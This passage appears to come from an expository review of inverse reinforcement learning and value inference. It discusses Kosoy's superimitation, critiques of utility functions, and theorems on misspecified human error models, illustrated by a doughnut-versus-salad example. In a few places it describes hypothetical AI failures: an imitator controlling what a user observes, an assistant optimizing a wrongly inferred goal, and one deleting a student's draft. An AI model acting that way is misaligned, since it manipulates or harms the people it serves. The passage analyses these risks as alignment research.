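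The idea of a vanishing error comes from learning theory. A good learning algorithm makes mistakes while it explores, but its average loss per step shrinks toward zero. Someone who moves to a new town might have 20 bad lunches before finding places they like. That is 20 percent of their first 100 lunches but only 0.2 percent of their first 10,000. Someone who buys a doughnut on every shop day will still be eating one at a fifth of their lunches after 10,000. If those doughnuts are errors, more experience does not remove them, so they would have to vanish in some other limit, such as unlimited time to think.

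Noise covers random slips, like the tea drinker's accidental coffees. Kosoy groups it with other effects that come from outside the person's reasoning, perhaps including addiction.

### Errors that people know about

Some errors that persist after people learn of them don't count against Kosoy's view. A gray patch looks darker when the patch beside it gets brighter, even after someone explains the illusion. *The Mechanical and the Rational* (2017) recounts how researchers first attributed this to wiring in the eye, then found that it happens in exactly the cases where it would be a reasonable inference in ordinary surroundings. A person who knows about the illusion still sees a difference between two identical patches, but won't bet that they differ. Their behavior changes even though their perception does not, and nobody would conclude that they want to see the patch as dark.

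Temptation is a harder case because knowing about it may change only some of a person's behavior. A sophisticated discounter takes a quiet street to avoid the doughnut shop, which is the kind of change Kosoy's argument requires, but still knowingly buys a doughnut when the detour is too long. Similarly, someone may buy nicotine patches and keep smoking. The recognition argument supports counting the smoking as an error if buying the patches is a better guide to what the person wants than smoking is, but it doesn't establish that this is so.

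Other people may never notice their own self-control problem, even when it harms them, as economists who model selective attention have shown. Someone who believes they can resist doughnuts has no reason to count how often they give in. For such a person, Kosoy's argument has to be about what they would do if they knew about the problem. We can't test that from a record of ten lunches, but we could from the person's whole policy, which includes how they would respond to being told.

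A change of behavior doesn't prove that the old behavior was an error either. A person who enjoys doughnuts might stop buying them because a colleague calls the habit irrational and they don't want to be teased. If we counted every habit that people drop under criticism as an error, we would remove a real taste from this person's values. The argument works best for mistakes of fact and calculation, where people usually agree on the correction, and worst for cravings and habits, where they often don't.

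### Why alignment presupposes values

Kosoy's other argument starts from the purpose of inferring values, which is to make an AI system act in accordance with what people value. She points out that calling a system "aligned", "good" or "safe" is a value judgment, and that anyone choosing between designs is acting on their own values. Alignment therefore makes sense only within a model in which people have more or less well-defined values and base their choices on them. She calls this model the *anthroposinepic* view, from Greek words for "human" and "coherent".

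She does not claim that the model is exactly true. She compares it to the sun's center of mass. Nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, so its center of mass is not perfectly defined, but astronomers can use it without trouble.

The argument is a good answer to someone who says that people have no values but still wants AI to be safe. It does not show that a person's values fit a single utility function, or that Kosoy's score would identify it. The comparison with the sun also works only if the vagueness is small. Astronomers who disagree about a few particles at the sun's edge will put its center in almost the same place, but two learners who disagree slightly about how complicated "near the shop" is can reach opposite conclusions about the doughnuts.

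### What a finite score leaves open

Real people have finite scores, and Kosoy suspects that this makes their utility functions somewhat ambiguous, and that a learner could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily, or perhaps in a risk-averse way. She adds that reconstructing utility functions needs much more research.

An arbitrary choice is harmless if the leading candidates recommend the same actions. In the bit calculation for the ten lunches, "values salad" ties with "values salad, except near the shop" when the exception costs 5.81 bits. An assistant that sends the person on a shop-free route to a salad satisfies both goals. A choice between "the doughnuts were lapses" and "the doughnuts were treats" matters more. Suppose the two readings score equally well and give tomorrow's routes these values:

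| Route | If they were lapses | If they were treats | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the shop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Around the shop | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A risk-averse assistant could choose the action with the best worst case, which here is to go around the shop. An assistant that picked a reading at random would send the person past the shop half the time.

But the rule needs a common scale for the two readings, and we cannot infer one from behavior, because rescaling a utility function does not change any choice. If we rescale each column so that its worse route is worth 0 and its better route 1, both routes have a worst case of 0 and the rule does not favor either. Someone would have to decide how bad a missed treat is compared with a lapse, which is close to the question the learner was supposed to answer.

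### Doing better than the person

Kosoy wants to use inferred goals for what she calls *superimitation*, in which one agent, the imitator, receives the policy of another, the original, and pursues the same goals significantly better. She describes inverse reinforcement learning as usually aiming for behavior that is as good as the original's, or better only because it is less noisy. A learner that watched the tea drinker for a year could spare them their 35 accidental coffees, but finding plans that the person could never have worked out would be a larger improvement.

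Her own theory makes it difficult for the imitator to improve on the original. She presumes that a learner can infer the utility function more or less perfectly only as the score g grows without limit, but in that limit the original is already optimal. At any finite score the imitator has room to improve, but errors in the inferred goal may cancel the benefit of pursuing it better.

The lunches show a small version of the problem. If the person had eaten salad on all ten days, a learner could be fairly sure that they wanted salad, and would have no lunches to change. With two doughnuts in the record, an imitator could replace both. Let p be the probability that they were lapses, and suppose that each replacement gains one unit if the doughnut was a lapse and loses one if it was a treat. The expected gain is then

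2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

This is 1.6 units if the learner is 90 percent sure of the lapses and nothing if it is 50 percent sure.

The imitator therefore needs some advantage over the original. Kosoy considers giving it more actions and observations, each matched to one of the original's so that the same utility function applies. But if the utility function refers to experiences, the imitator might satisfy it by having the apparent experience of a person enjoying lunch, which does the actual person no good. In another version, the imitator works alongside the person, sees what they see and optimizes their utility function. It could then raise the person's utility by controlling what they observe, so Kosoy calls this version an experience machine, after the thought experiment about a device that supplies pleasant experiences in place of real events.

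She hopes a better account of what utility functions refer to will solve these problems. Even then, the imitator would be superior only in its senses and controls, and she wants it to think better too.

Kosoy's proposed remedy is to give the imitator more computing power. She uses a *metacognitive agent*, which has an internal interface for running programs and reading the results, as well as ordinary actions and observations. An imitator with better hardware can run the same programs faster, or run some that the original cannot. If a person wants noodles but can't find the way through the alleys, the imitator can work out the route. Kosoy expects to study a limit in which both agents approach the ability to run every computation, but at different speeds. The imitator could then be ahead of the original at each stage, even though both end up optimal.

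More computing power makes the imitator better at pursuing a goal, but it doesn't by itself correct a wrongly inferred goal. An imitator that mistook a person's lapses into eating doughnuts for deliberate treats would become very efficient at supplying doughnuts. The problem would remain for the perfect agent with one flaw, even in the limit where Kosoy expects inference to be sharp, because the flawed goal scores infinitely higher than the intended one.

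### Thoughts as part of behavior

The internal interface also gives the learner more to observe. For a metacognitive agent, running a program is an action and reading the result is an observation, so its policy includes how it deliberates. Kosoy suspects that a version of her score for such agents would treat some of a person's inner mental life in this way. If someone spends ten minutes trying to work out the way to the noodle shop, then gives up and eats at the café, their deliberation suggests that they wanted noodles, even though they look from outside like a person who wanted the café.

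This partly answers the objection that values are not visible in outward behavior, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. A contrived goal can reward exactly these thoughts followed by these actions, so the learner still needs the penalty for complexity.

This approach also requires deciding what counts as a person's inputs and outputs. Kosoy asks whether they are light on the retina and muscle contractions, or signals at the edge of the brain or of the cortex, and whether inner monologue counts. The choice affects how to interpret smoking, for example. If the agent ends at the muscles, lighting a cigarette is something it does, but if the agent is some smaller process in the brain, a craving may be one of the conditions it has to cope with.

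She proposes to find the boundary mathematically with *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of which computations the universe is running. The agency score would pick out which of those computations are agents. The proposed AI would then go through each hypothesis it has about the universe and

1. find all the agents in it;
2. identify the user, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one;
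3. infer the user's utility function.

In the simplest version, it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using in each hypothesis the utility function of that hypothesis's user.

The AI would identify the user by looking for the agent it is in close two-way contact with early on, such as a person who reads its screen while it watches them through a camera. It would infer values only from the user's past, before it began to influence them. This removes one reason to manipulate people, because changing what they want would not change the goal the AI serves.

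The AI is also supposed to start from the user's beliefs, but Kosoy expects it to have more evidence than the user, so it can correct false ones. Suppose the person thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the salad bar is closed, and the AI receives an opening notice that is 99 times as likely if the bar is open. By Bayes' rule, the person's odds of one to nine in favor of "open" become 11 to one, so the AI suggests the salad bar. This helps when the person lacks information, but a person who would not revise their beliefs after seeing the notice has a different problem.

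### Several selves

One objection is that a person may be several agents with different goals, or one agent whose preferences change over time, as in hyperbolic discounting. Kosoy replies that her framework may need an extension to handle this, but that *superrationality* may also make one unnecessary. Agents who know they reason alike can treat their separate choices as a single choice and pick what is best for them jointly, so that they behave like one agent.

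The hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, who prefers the doughnut at the shop by 6 to 5, shows how this could work. Suppose they will be back every five steps, and believe that whatever they choose now they will choose every time. They should then add up the discounted values of all the visits:

| Visits considered | Always a doughnut | Always a salad |
|---|---|---|
| This one | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| This one and three more | 7.92 | 7.85 |
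| This one and four more | 8.21 | 8.30 |

Even the tempted self prefers the rule of always eating salad when it considers four or more future visits, so nobody has to override that self in favor of an earlier plan.

The person in the example bought doughnuts on both shop days, so if they were tempted, their selves did not cooperate in this way. A learner could attribute this to limited reasoning and conclude that the selves would have cooperated if the person had thought it through. But the same purchases also fit someone whose selves all like doughnuts and so have nothing to agree about.

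Lasting changes in a person's preferences are a further difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is unclear what it means to align an AI with someone whose preferences change over time or conflict between contexts. Kosoy's rule of learning only from the user's past protects the user from manipulation, but it could also lead the AI to keep pursuing values the user has since given up, unless the inferred utility function allows for changes of mind.

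Kosoy's general policy is to start with the simplest model, which treats a person as one agent, and to abandon it only when researchers understand it well and can see that it is inadequate. She doubts that philosophical argument alone can settle the matter, and wants to compare the finished theory with cognitive science. This order of research is reasonable, but for now it leaves open how her theory should treat the doughnuts if the person's selves disagree.

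### Whether people have utility functions at all

Besides objecting to the neglect of time, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences, because people sometimes have no preference between two options but do not regard them as equally good. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

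No utility function can represent this person exactly. Suppose they have no preference between staying and moving, and still have none when offered a small payment to stay, although they would rather stay with the payment than without it. If moving had the same utility as staying unpaid, it would have less utility than staying with the payment, which implies a preference they don't have. Any other utility for moving would imply a preference between moving and staying unpaid. An AI that acted on such a utility might steer the person toward one country before they had formed a view.

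The traditional defense of utility functions is that anyone with incomplete preferences can be exploited. A trader could get such a person to swap staying with the payment for moving, and then swap moving for staying without the payment, leaving them worse off than when they began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. They would then refuse the second swap, and their preferences could remain incomplete.

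Kosoy treats theorems in favor of expected utility as evidence rather than watertight proofs, and gives more weight to the work that expected utility supports, including control theory and game theory. She thinks a productive critic should offer a clearly better alternative, or show that some very concrete problem cannot be solved without one. She notes that some useful departures from the standard theory, such as choosing at random among the best few options, can be rewritten in its terms.

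Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an alternative with three stages. A person first evaluates each option by separate standards, such as health, beauty or honesty. They then weigh these evaluations against each other, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decide. In the lunch example, the learner would infer that the person judges salad healthier and doughnuts more enjoyable, and perhaps that they have never settled how to trade health against enjoyment. This describes some people better than a single number would, but the learner must infer more from the same ten choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not contain enough information, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about evaluative words.

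The two sides agree more about mistakes than about values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to explain many biases as the sensible use of limited resources, and they think this assumption may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. They would also consider a utility function less plausible if it takes a great deal of computation, much as Kosoy wants her measure to account for computing time. But where several utility functions fit a person about equally well, Kosoy would resolve the ambiguity, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes accept it as a fact about what the person wants.

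Some researchers who accept expected utility for ideal agents doubt that there is a comparably clean theory of limited agents. They expect a collection of models, each useful for some aspect of thinking. Others answer that a theory of limited agents must turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear, which gives researchers something to aim for. This requirement would constrain such a theory but doesn't show that one exists. If the doubters are right, systems that infer human values will still need lists of particular errors, which may leave some out.

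### The state of the program

Kosoy first called the alignment method PreDCA, then physicalist superimitation, and now calls it *computational superimitation*, or COSI. She has also renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism *formal computational realism*. In the earlier form of that theory, an agent could not count the running of a computation as bad. This would have been a serious defect in a theory of human values, since people want to prevent some experiences. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a seemingly satisfactory solution.

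In 2023, Kosoy described the alignment method as an informal model. She planned to make it rigorous first under unrealistic assumptions, such as unlimited computing time, and then under progressively more realistic ones. A later progress note lists advances in related mathematics, including a new approach to bargaining between agents, but still describes an in-depth analysis of metacognitive agents as pending. Kosoy has more recently posted work on learning theory, including a setting in which a learner may give several predictions at once. This work bears on how agents learn under uncertainty, and only indirectly on what people value.

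Kosoy has since written that she hopes eventually to build a superintelligent AI on this method or a successor. Her conditions include a much more developed theory, links to fields such as cognitive science, and tests on scaled-down models. She would also build it only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of the agency score or of superimitation on human data. By contrast, Evans and colleagues have tested their explicit model of temptation against human judgments, and Ghosal and colleagues have fitted the Boltzmann model to people's choices. A modest first test of Kosoy's approach would be to score candidate goals for people whose aims are already known, such as chess players of different strengths, and check whether winning scores highest. Kosoy's measure is not computable as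 defined, so even this test would need an approximation that accounts for computing time.

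## What a wrong error model does to the inferred values

Any error model that a learner uses for real people will be partly wrong, because nobody has a complete account of how people turn values into actions. Better psychology should gradually improve the inferences if a small mismatch between the model and the person causes only a small error in the inferred values. But if a small mismatch can cause a large error, a nearly correct model may be no safer than a crude one.

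### Good predictions, wrong values

Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans point out that a model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99 percent of the time. A model with the right goal can do better if its details are right, but one that wrongly predicts two days off is correct only 98 percent of the time. A learner that picks the more accurate of these two models will pick the one with the wrong values, and an assistant that relied on it would find the person more boring tasks.

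A richer record might reveal the goal, since a student who is preparing for an exam reads different pages from one who likes reading. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable but cite a historical case as a warning. Linguists expected models that represent grammatical structure to predict text better than models that use only the preceding few words, but for a long time the simpler models did better.

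The same post follows the inference day by day in a version of the procrastination example. After six days of waiting, a model without hyperbolic discounting assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about her task. When she finished it on the ninth and last day, that probability returned to roughly its starting value, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A model with discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

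A learner can also be wrong about which actions are possible. If a person skips the salad bar because it takes only cash and they have none, a learner without this information may infer that they dislike salad.

Accurate predictions are even less reassuring when a machine acts on the inferred values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of learning from human ratings, explains that optimizing a learned reward changes which situations occur, so a good fit to the original data does not guarantee good results. For example, an assistant that took the two doughnuts as evidence that the person strongly likes them might route the person past the shop every day, although the record includes only two days when the person passed it.

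### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong error model matters for a range of biases. They used simulated people because researchers cannot choose a real person's biases and have no independent record of that person's true reward function to check an inference against.

Their starting point is the Bellman update, a standard way to compute the value V(s) of being in situation s:

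V_new(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V_old(s′)]

For each action a, the update averages over the possible next situations s′, adding the immediate reward r to the discounted value of what follows. It then takes the best action. A perfect planner repeats the update until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues produced eight biases by altering parts of this procedure:

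| Part altered | Bias | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Boltzmann noise | Chooses better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as nearly certain |
| Probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward r | Prospect bias | Is less sensitive to larger amounts, and can weigh losses more than gains |
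| Adding up rewards | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discount factor γ | Myopic discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Number of updates | Myopic planning | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Discounting formula | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and less steeply later |

Each bias has a parameter for its strength. The illusion of control, for instance, raises every probability to the power n and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With n = 2, chances of 80 and 20 percent become 94 and 6 percent.

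The first tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The learner considered 64 reward functions and observed the simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps. It applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any failure came from the behavior or the error model, not from approximation. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A perfect score is 0, and a learner that ignored the behavior and gave all 64 reward functions equal probability would score ln 64, or 4.16.

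They also used a five-by-five grid with icy ground, holes and two rewards, and a driving simulation in which a car had to merge into another lane.

### Worse than ignoring the behavior

When the simulated person had a systematic bias and the learner assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10, the learner did badly at inferring the person's values in both the random environments and the driving task. The learner's error model affected the results much more than the person's particular bias did. In some cases the learner would have done better by ignoring the behavior and keeping its prior probabilities.

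This example shows how evidence can do harm. Suppose the learner knows that a salad is worth 10 to someone and thinks a doughnut is equally likely to be worth 8 or 12. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so at the shop the salad's delayed benefit feels worth 5, and they buy the doughnut in either case. If they do this twice, the purchases give no information about which value is right.

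A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 treats the doughnut purchases as informative. It assigns a probability of 0.88 to a purchase by someone who values a doughnut at 12, and 0.12 to a purchase by someone who values it at 8. After two purchases, it assigns a probability of 0.98 to the value of 12.

| Learner | Log loss if the value is 8 | Log loss if the value is 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the lunches | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
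| Knows about the discounting | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Assumes Boltzmann noise | 4.02 | 0.02 | 2.02 |

The Boltzmann learner is right half the time, but the scoring heavily penalizes its confidence when it is wrong. More shop days would make its average score worse.

Chan and colleagues' grid shows the same mechanism. A person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the other is more than four steps away. A Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other.

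An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage. In many simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. A learner that confused the two kinds of myopia, treating a person with a short planning horizon as one with a low discount factor or the reverse, also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. This is encouraging for explicit error models, because a researcher is more likely to know that people are short-sighted than exactly how short-sighted they are.

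### When a bias reveals more

When the learner has the correct error model, a biased person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, contrary to what Chan and colleagues expected. In the random environments, given 30 steps of data, every bias except prospect bias gave better inferences than rational behavior at some strength, seven of the eight in all. Optimism did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Despite its name, the illusion of control at n = 0.1 makes the simulated person underestimate their control, because outcomes look almost equally likely to them.

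These comparisons used the most favorable strength of each bias, and at many other strengths inference was worse than with a rational person. They show that a bias can improve inference, but not that real people's biases do.

The lunch example shows how if we make the doughnut worth either 2 or 8 and keep the salad at 10. A patient person eats the salad in both cases, so a learner can't tell from their lunch which value is right. To the person with k = 1, the salad feels worth 5, so they eat the salad if the doughnut is worth 2 and buy the doughnut if it is worth 8. A learner that knows about the discounting can therefore tell which value is right from one lunch.

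Discounting helps here because it lowers the person's switching point between lunches from 10 to 5, which lies between the two values the learner wants to tell apart. When the candidates were 8 and 12, only the patient person's switching point fell between them, so the impatient person's choice revealed nothing. Whether a bias makes behavior more informative therefore depends on which values the learner is comparing.

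Noise can also help. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a rational person's behavior reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann person's policy reveals it completely. In their proof, one action has an unknown positive reward and the other a reward of 0. If salad is better than a doughnut by 1, 2 or 3 units, a rational person always eats salad. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 eats it 73, 88 or 95 percent of the time, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals how much better salad is.

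The proof assumes that the learner knows the whole policy and β, which it could not infer from the ten lunches. Even if it knew β, it would need about 150 lunches to distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 3 with a 5 percent chance of error either way.

In the driving simulation, Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. The learner knew this number and had to identify which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A second learner, using a faster approximate method, estimated the reward function directly:

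| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of the second learner's estimate to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much weight they put on speed, so the first learner ended at the 25 percent it started from. Drivers with shorter horizons went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The last column is weaker evidence because Chan and colleagues started the second learner's search at the true reward.

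Later simulations are consistent with the finding about noise. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested whether learners could infer what each player in a three-player game wanted and how much the players cared about one another. Inference was difficult when the players were very random or fully deterministic.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. They did not test this on people, and a demonstrator who misjudged how short-sightedly to act would introduce a new mismatch.

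### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the error in the reward must shrink as the error model improves. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the person takes action a with probability q(a) and the model predicts p(a), the divergence is

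KL = Σ q(a) log(q(a) / p(a))

It is zero when the two agree, and grows as the person does more things the model considers unlikely.

They first prove that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a tiny mismatch between the error model and a person's behavior can make the inferred reward very wrong. For any error model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose true reward is very far from the inferred one, even though their behavior is as close to the model as one likes in every situation and their most likely actions are exactly the observed ones.

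The proof constructs this person by adding a quirk. Suppose people can choose any mixture of salad and doughnut for lunch, and the learner sees one lunch that is all doughnut and infers a strong liking for doughnuts. But the person might want almost pure salad and have an odd attraction to mixtures very close to pure doughnut. If the range of those mixtures is narrow enough, the attraction makes the observed lunch the most likely one but hardly changes the person's overall probabilities.

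Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because someone has to design the quirk around the particular data. The person would also rarely produce those data, since the narrow range has a tiny total probability.

Their second result limits the average error over the records a person is likely to produce. Let θ be the numbers that describe a reward function, with θ* for the true ones and θ̃ for the learner's estimate. Under a condition on the policies, with a constant c that comes from it,

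average of (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) × average KL

The condition is *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as a reward increases, further increases must not make it more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

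With unlimited data, the learner picks the reward that best predicts the person's actions. Under the condition, predictions get worse by at least c/2 times the squared distance from that reward. No model can predict better than the person's actual probabilities, and the true reward falls short of those by the KL divergence, so it predicts worse than the learner's choice by at most that amount. Therefore (c/2) × distance² is at most KL, where distance is measured between the true and inferred rewards, and this gives the limit.

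The theorem is little help with the doughnut shop. If a doughnut is worth 8 and a salad 10, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives a doughnut a probability of 0.12, but the person buys one every time. The divergence on shop days is then ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, three times the 0.69 for a model that gives each lunch a probability of one half. If the learner considers value gaps of up to 2 units either way, c is about 0.105, so the theorem limits the squared error to about 40, though it can't exceed 16 anyway. The theorem helps when a model is nearly right, but a systematic error that the model omits can make it badly wrong in the situations where the error occurs.

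Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, then

average KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. They have a similar formula for false beliefs about what actions do. These limits can be loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the formula allows a divergence of 3.6, although the two people would probably behave almost identically.

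In simulations, the reward errors were smaller than such worst cases suggest. Hong and colleagues tested short-sightedness and overconfidence about control on three small grids, where the learner had to infer how much the person valued reaching a goal. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues used, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from players who misjudged the craft's thrust or were still learning to fly it. In each case, the reward error rose steadily with the divergence.

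Unlike Chan and colleagues, Hong and colleagues used human data in one of their experiments. Ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a program to imitate their combined play. Like the players in the earlier study, these players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. The learner's error model mixed near-perfect play with the imitation, and the estimate of the pad's position improved as the share of imitation rose.

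The experiment is a favorable test because the learner had to infer only one number and its error model moved directly toward the behavior that generated the data. If a psychologist adds temptation to a model but leaves out false beliefs, the model may not move directly toward people's actual behavior.

### What each standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition of when a wrong error model is harmless. Let p be the error model that the learner assumes and q the one that really produces the person's behavior. Then p is *robust to misspecification with q* if

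1. whenever p(R₁) = q(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
2. whenever p(R₁) = p(R₂), they are also equivalent;
3. p can produce every policy that q can produce;
4. p and q are different.

The first condition is the most important. It requires that if a person with reward R₂ behaves according to q, and the learner finds a reward R₁ that explains this behavior under p, then R₁ is as good as the true reward R₂. The second condition requires the learner to succeed when its model is correct, the third ensures that it never sees behavior its model rules out, and the fourth requires p and q to differ.

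"Equivalent" can have a weaker or a stronger meaning. Two reward functions may agree on which policies are best, or they may rank all policies in the same order. The stronger meaning matters when an assistant has to choose between imperfect options. The theorems, which assume unlimited data, give these answers for the three standard models:

| Assumed model | Finds the best policies despite | Ranks all policies correctly despite |
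|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | No mismatch | No mismatch, and can fail even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann | Any mismatch that leaves the best action the most frequent | A wrong β only |
| Maximum entropy | Some mismatches, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

In the maximum-entropy model, a person values keeping their behavior random. Assuming perfect optimality is the riskiest choice, which supports the usual preference for noise models, although the Boltzmann model still fails in the doughnut shop example.

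None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. None is robust to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to, either. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022.

### Arbitrarily small mismatches

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the yes-or-no notion of equivalence with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a learner with an error that large has learned very little. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor is wrong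 by any amount, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5.

As with hyperbolic discounting, the problem comes from rewards that cancel. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the true one is 0.89. Adding 900 to the reward for turning onto the road to the salad bar and subtracting 1,000 at the next step has no net effect at 0.9, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the learner can't determine whether these amounts are part of the person's reward function. At 0.89 they leave 10 units in favor of the salad road, enough to outweigh any lunch in the example. A smaller mismatch would have the same effect with larger numbers.

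A similar argument applies to what actions lead to. A huge reward for finding the salad bar open and an equal penalty for finding it closed cancel if the chance that it is open is exactly 50 percent, but not if it is 51 percent.

Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in a policy can reverse the inferred ranking under any error model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward. With β = 1, someone who values salad 0.01 units more than a doughnut eats salad 50.25 percent of the time, while someone with the opposite preference eats it 49.75 percent. Reversing the ranking does little harm in this example because the person is nearly indifferent. It would do more harm to someone who cared a lot but chose very carelessly.

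These theorems rest on different assumptions from Hong and colleagues' reassuring one, which they seem to contradict. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes the canceling rewards of 900 and −1,000. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and they also object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards. By that measure, doubling every reward moves a reward function a long way without changing any preference, while a reward function with very small values is close to its exact opposite.

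Their analysis considers the worst case, so a single contrived pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards, for example to meals, may avoid some of the failures, provided the restriction is true.

More recent work has kept to more manageable mismatches. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee for a person who, in every environment the learner considers, behaves like a noisy optimizer of a reward function close to their true one. This covers a wrong noise level, which only rescales the reward. The proof excludes people who never make random errors, because the noise makes the reward identifiable, much as in Chan and colleagues' example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues address a different mismatch, pointing out that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people, including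 those of Evans, Reddy and Laidlaw, assume a policy that doesn't change over time.

The 2026 guarantee is that, given enough data, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the person's own behavior would. That may be good enough for someone who loses only a little by misjudging what they want, but it would allow an assistant to keep buying doughnuts for the person who always gives in at the doughnut shop.

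## Learning the error model from data

A researcher could train a flexible model on many examples of a person's behavior to learn how that person turns values into actions, instead of assuming beforehand that the person is impatient or short-sighted.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested whether a learner can infer people's biases from data. One of its examples is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. This is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long work will take. A learner that instead attributed the student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys them. An assistant could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

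Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a program free to learn any error model cannot identify the right one from data alone. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar environments, so that many tasks provide evidence about one error model. They consider this a strong assumption, since people may have different habits for different tasks. It is also not enough, because someone who always maximizes a reward behaves identically to someone who always minimizes its negative. So they also assume either that the researcher knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

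### A neural network in place of the person

The error model in their method is a *differentiable planner*, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. "Differentiable" means the learner can calculate how a small change to the network's settings, or to the reward, would change the policy. If the learner knows the rewards, it can adjust the settings until the network's policies match the person's. It can then hold the settings fixed and adjust the reward in a new task until the policy matches there too.

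If the learner knows none of the rewards, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It uses this network to make a first guess at the person's rewards, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. The method uses the assumption that people are close to optimal only to set the initial network and rewards.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people in small grid mazes with seven rewarding or penalizing squares. Five kinds had a bias: naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon, or too much or too little confidence that an action would have its most likely result. A sixth kind had no bias, and each kind also had a noisy version. The learner received 8,000 policies. In the version with known rewards, it also received the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

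For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann planner and kept that assumption fixed. They also tried a conventional planning algorithm that assumed near-optimal behavior. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine would obtain by planning perfectly for the inferred reward, in percent:

| Error model | All 12 kinds | No bias, no noise | Naive, no noise | Naive, noisy |
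|---|---|---|---|---|
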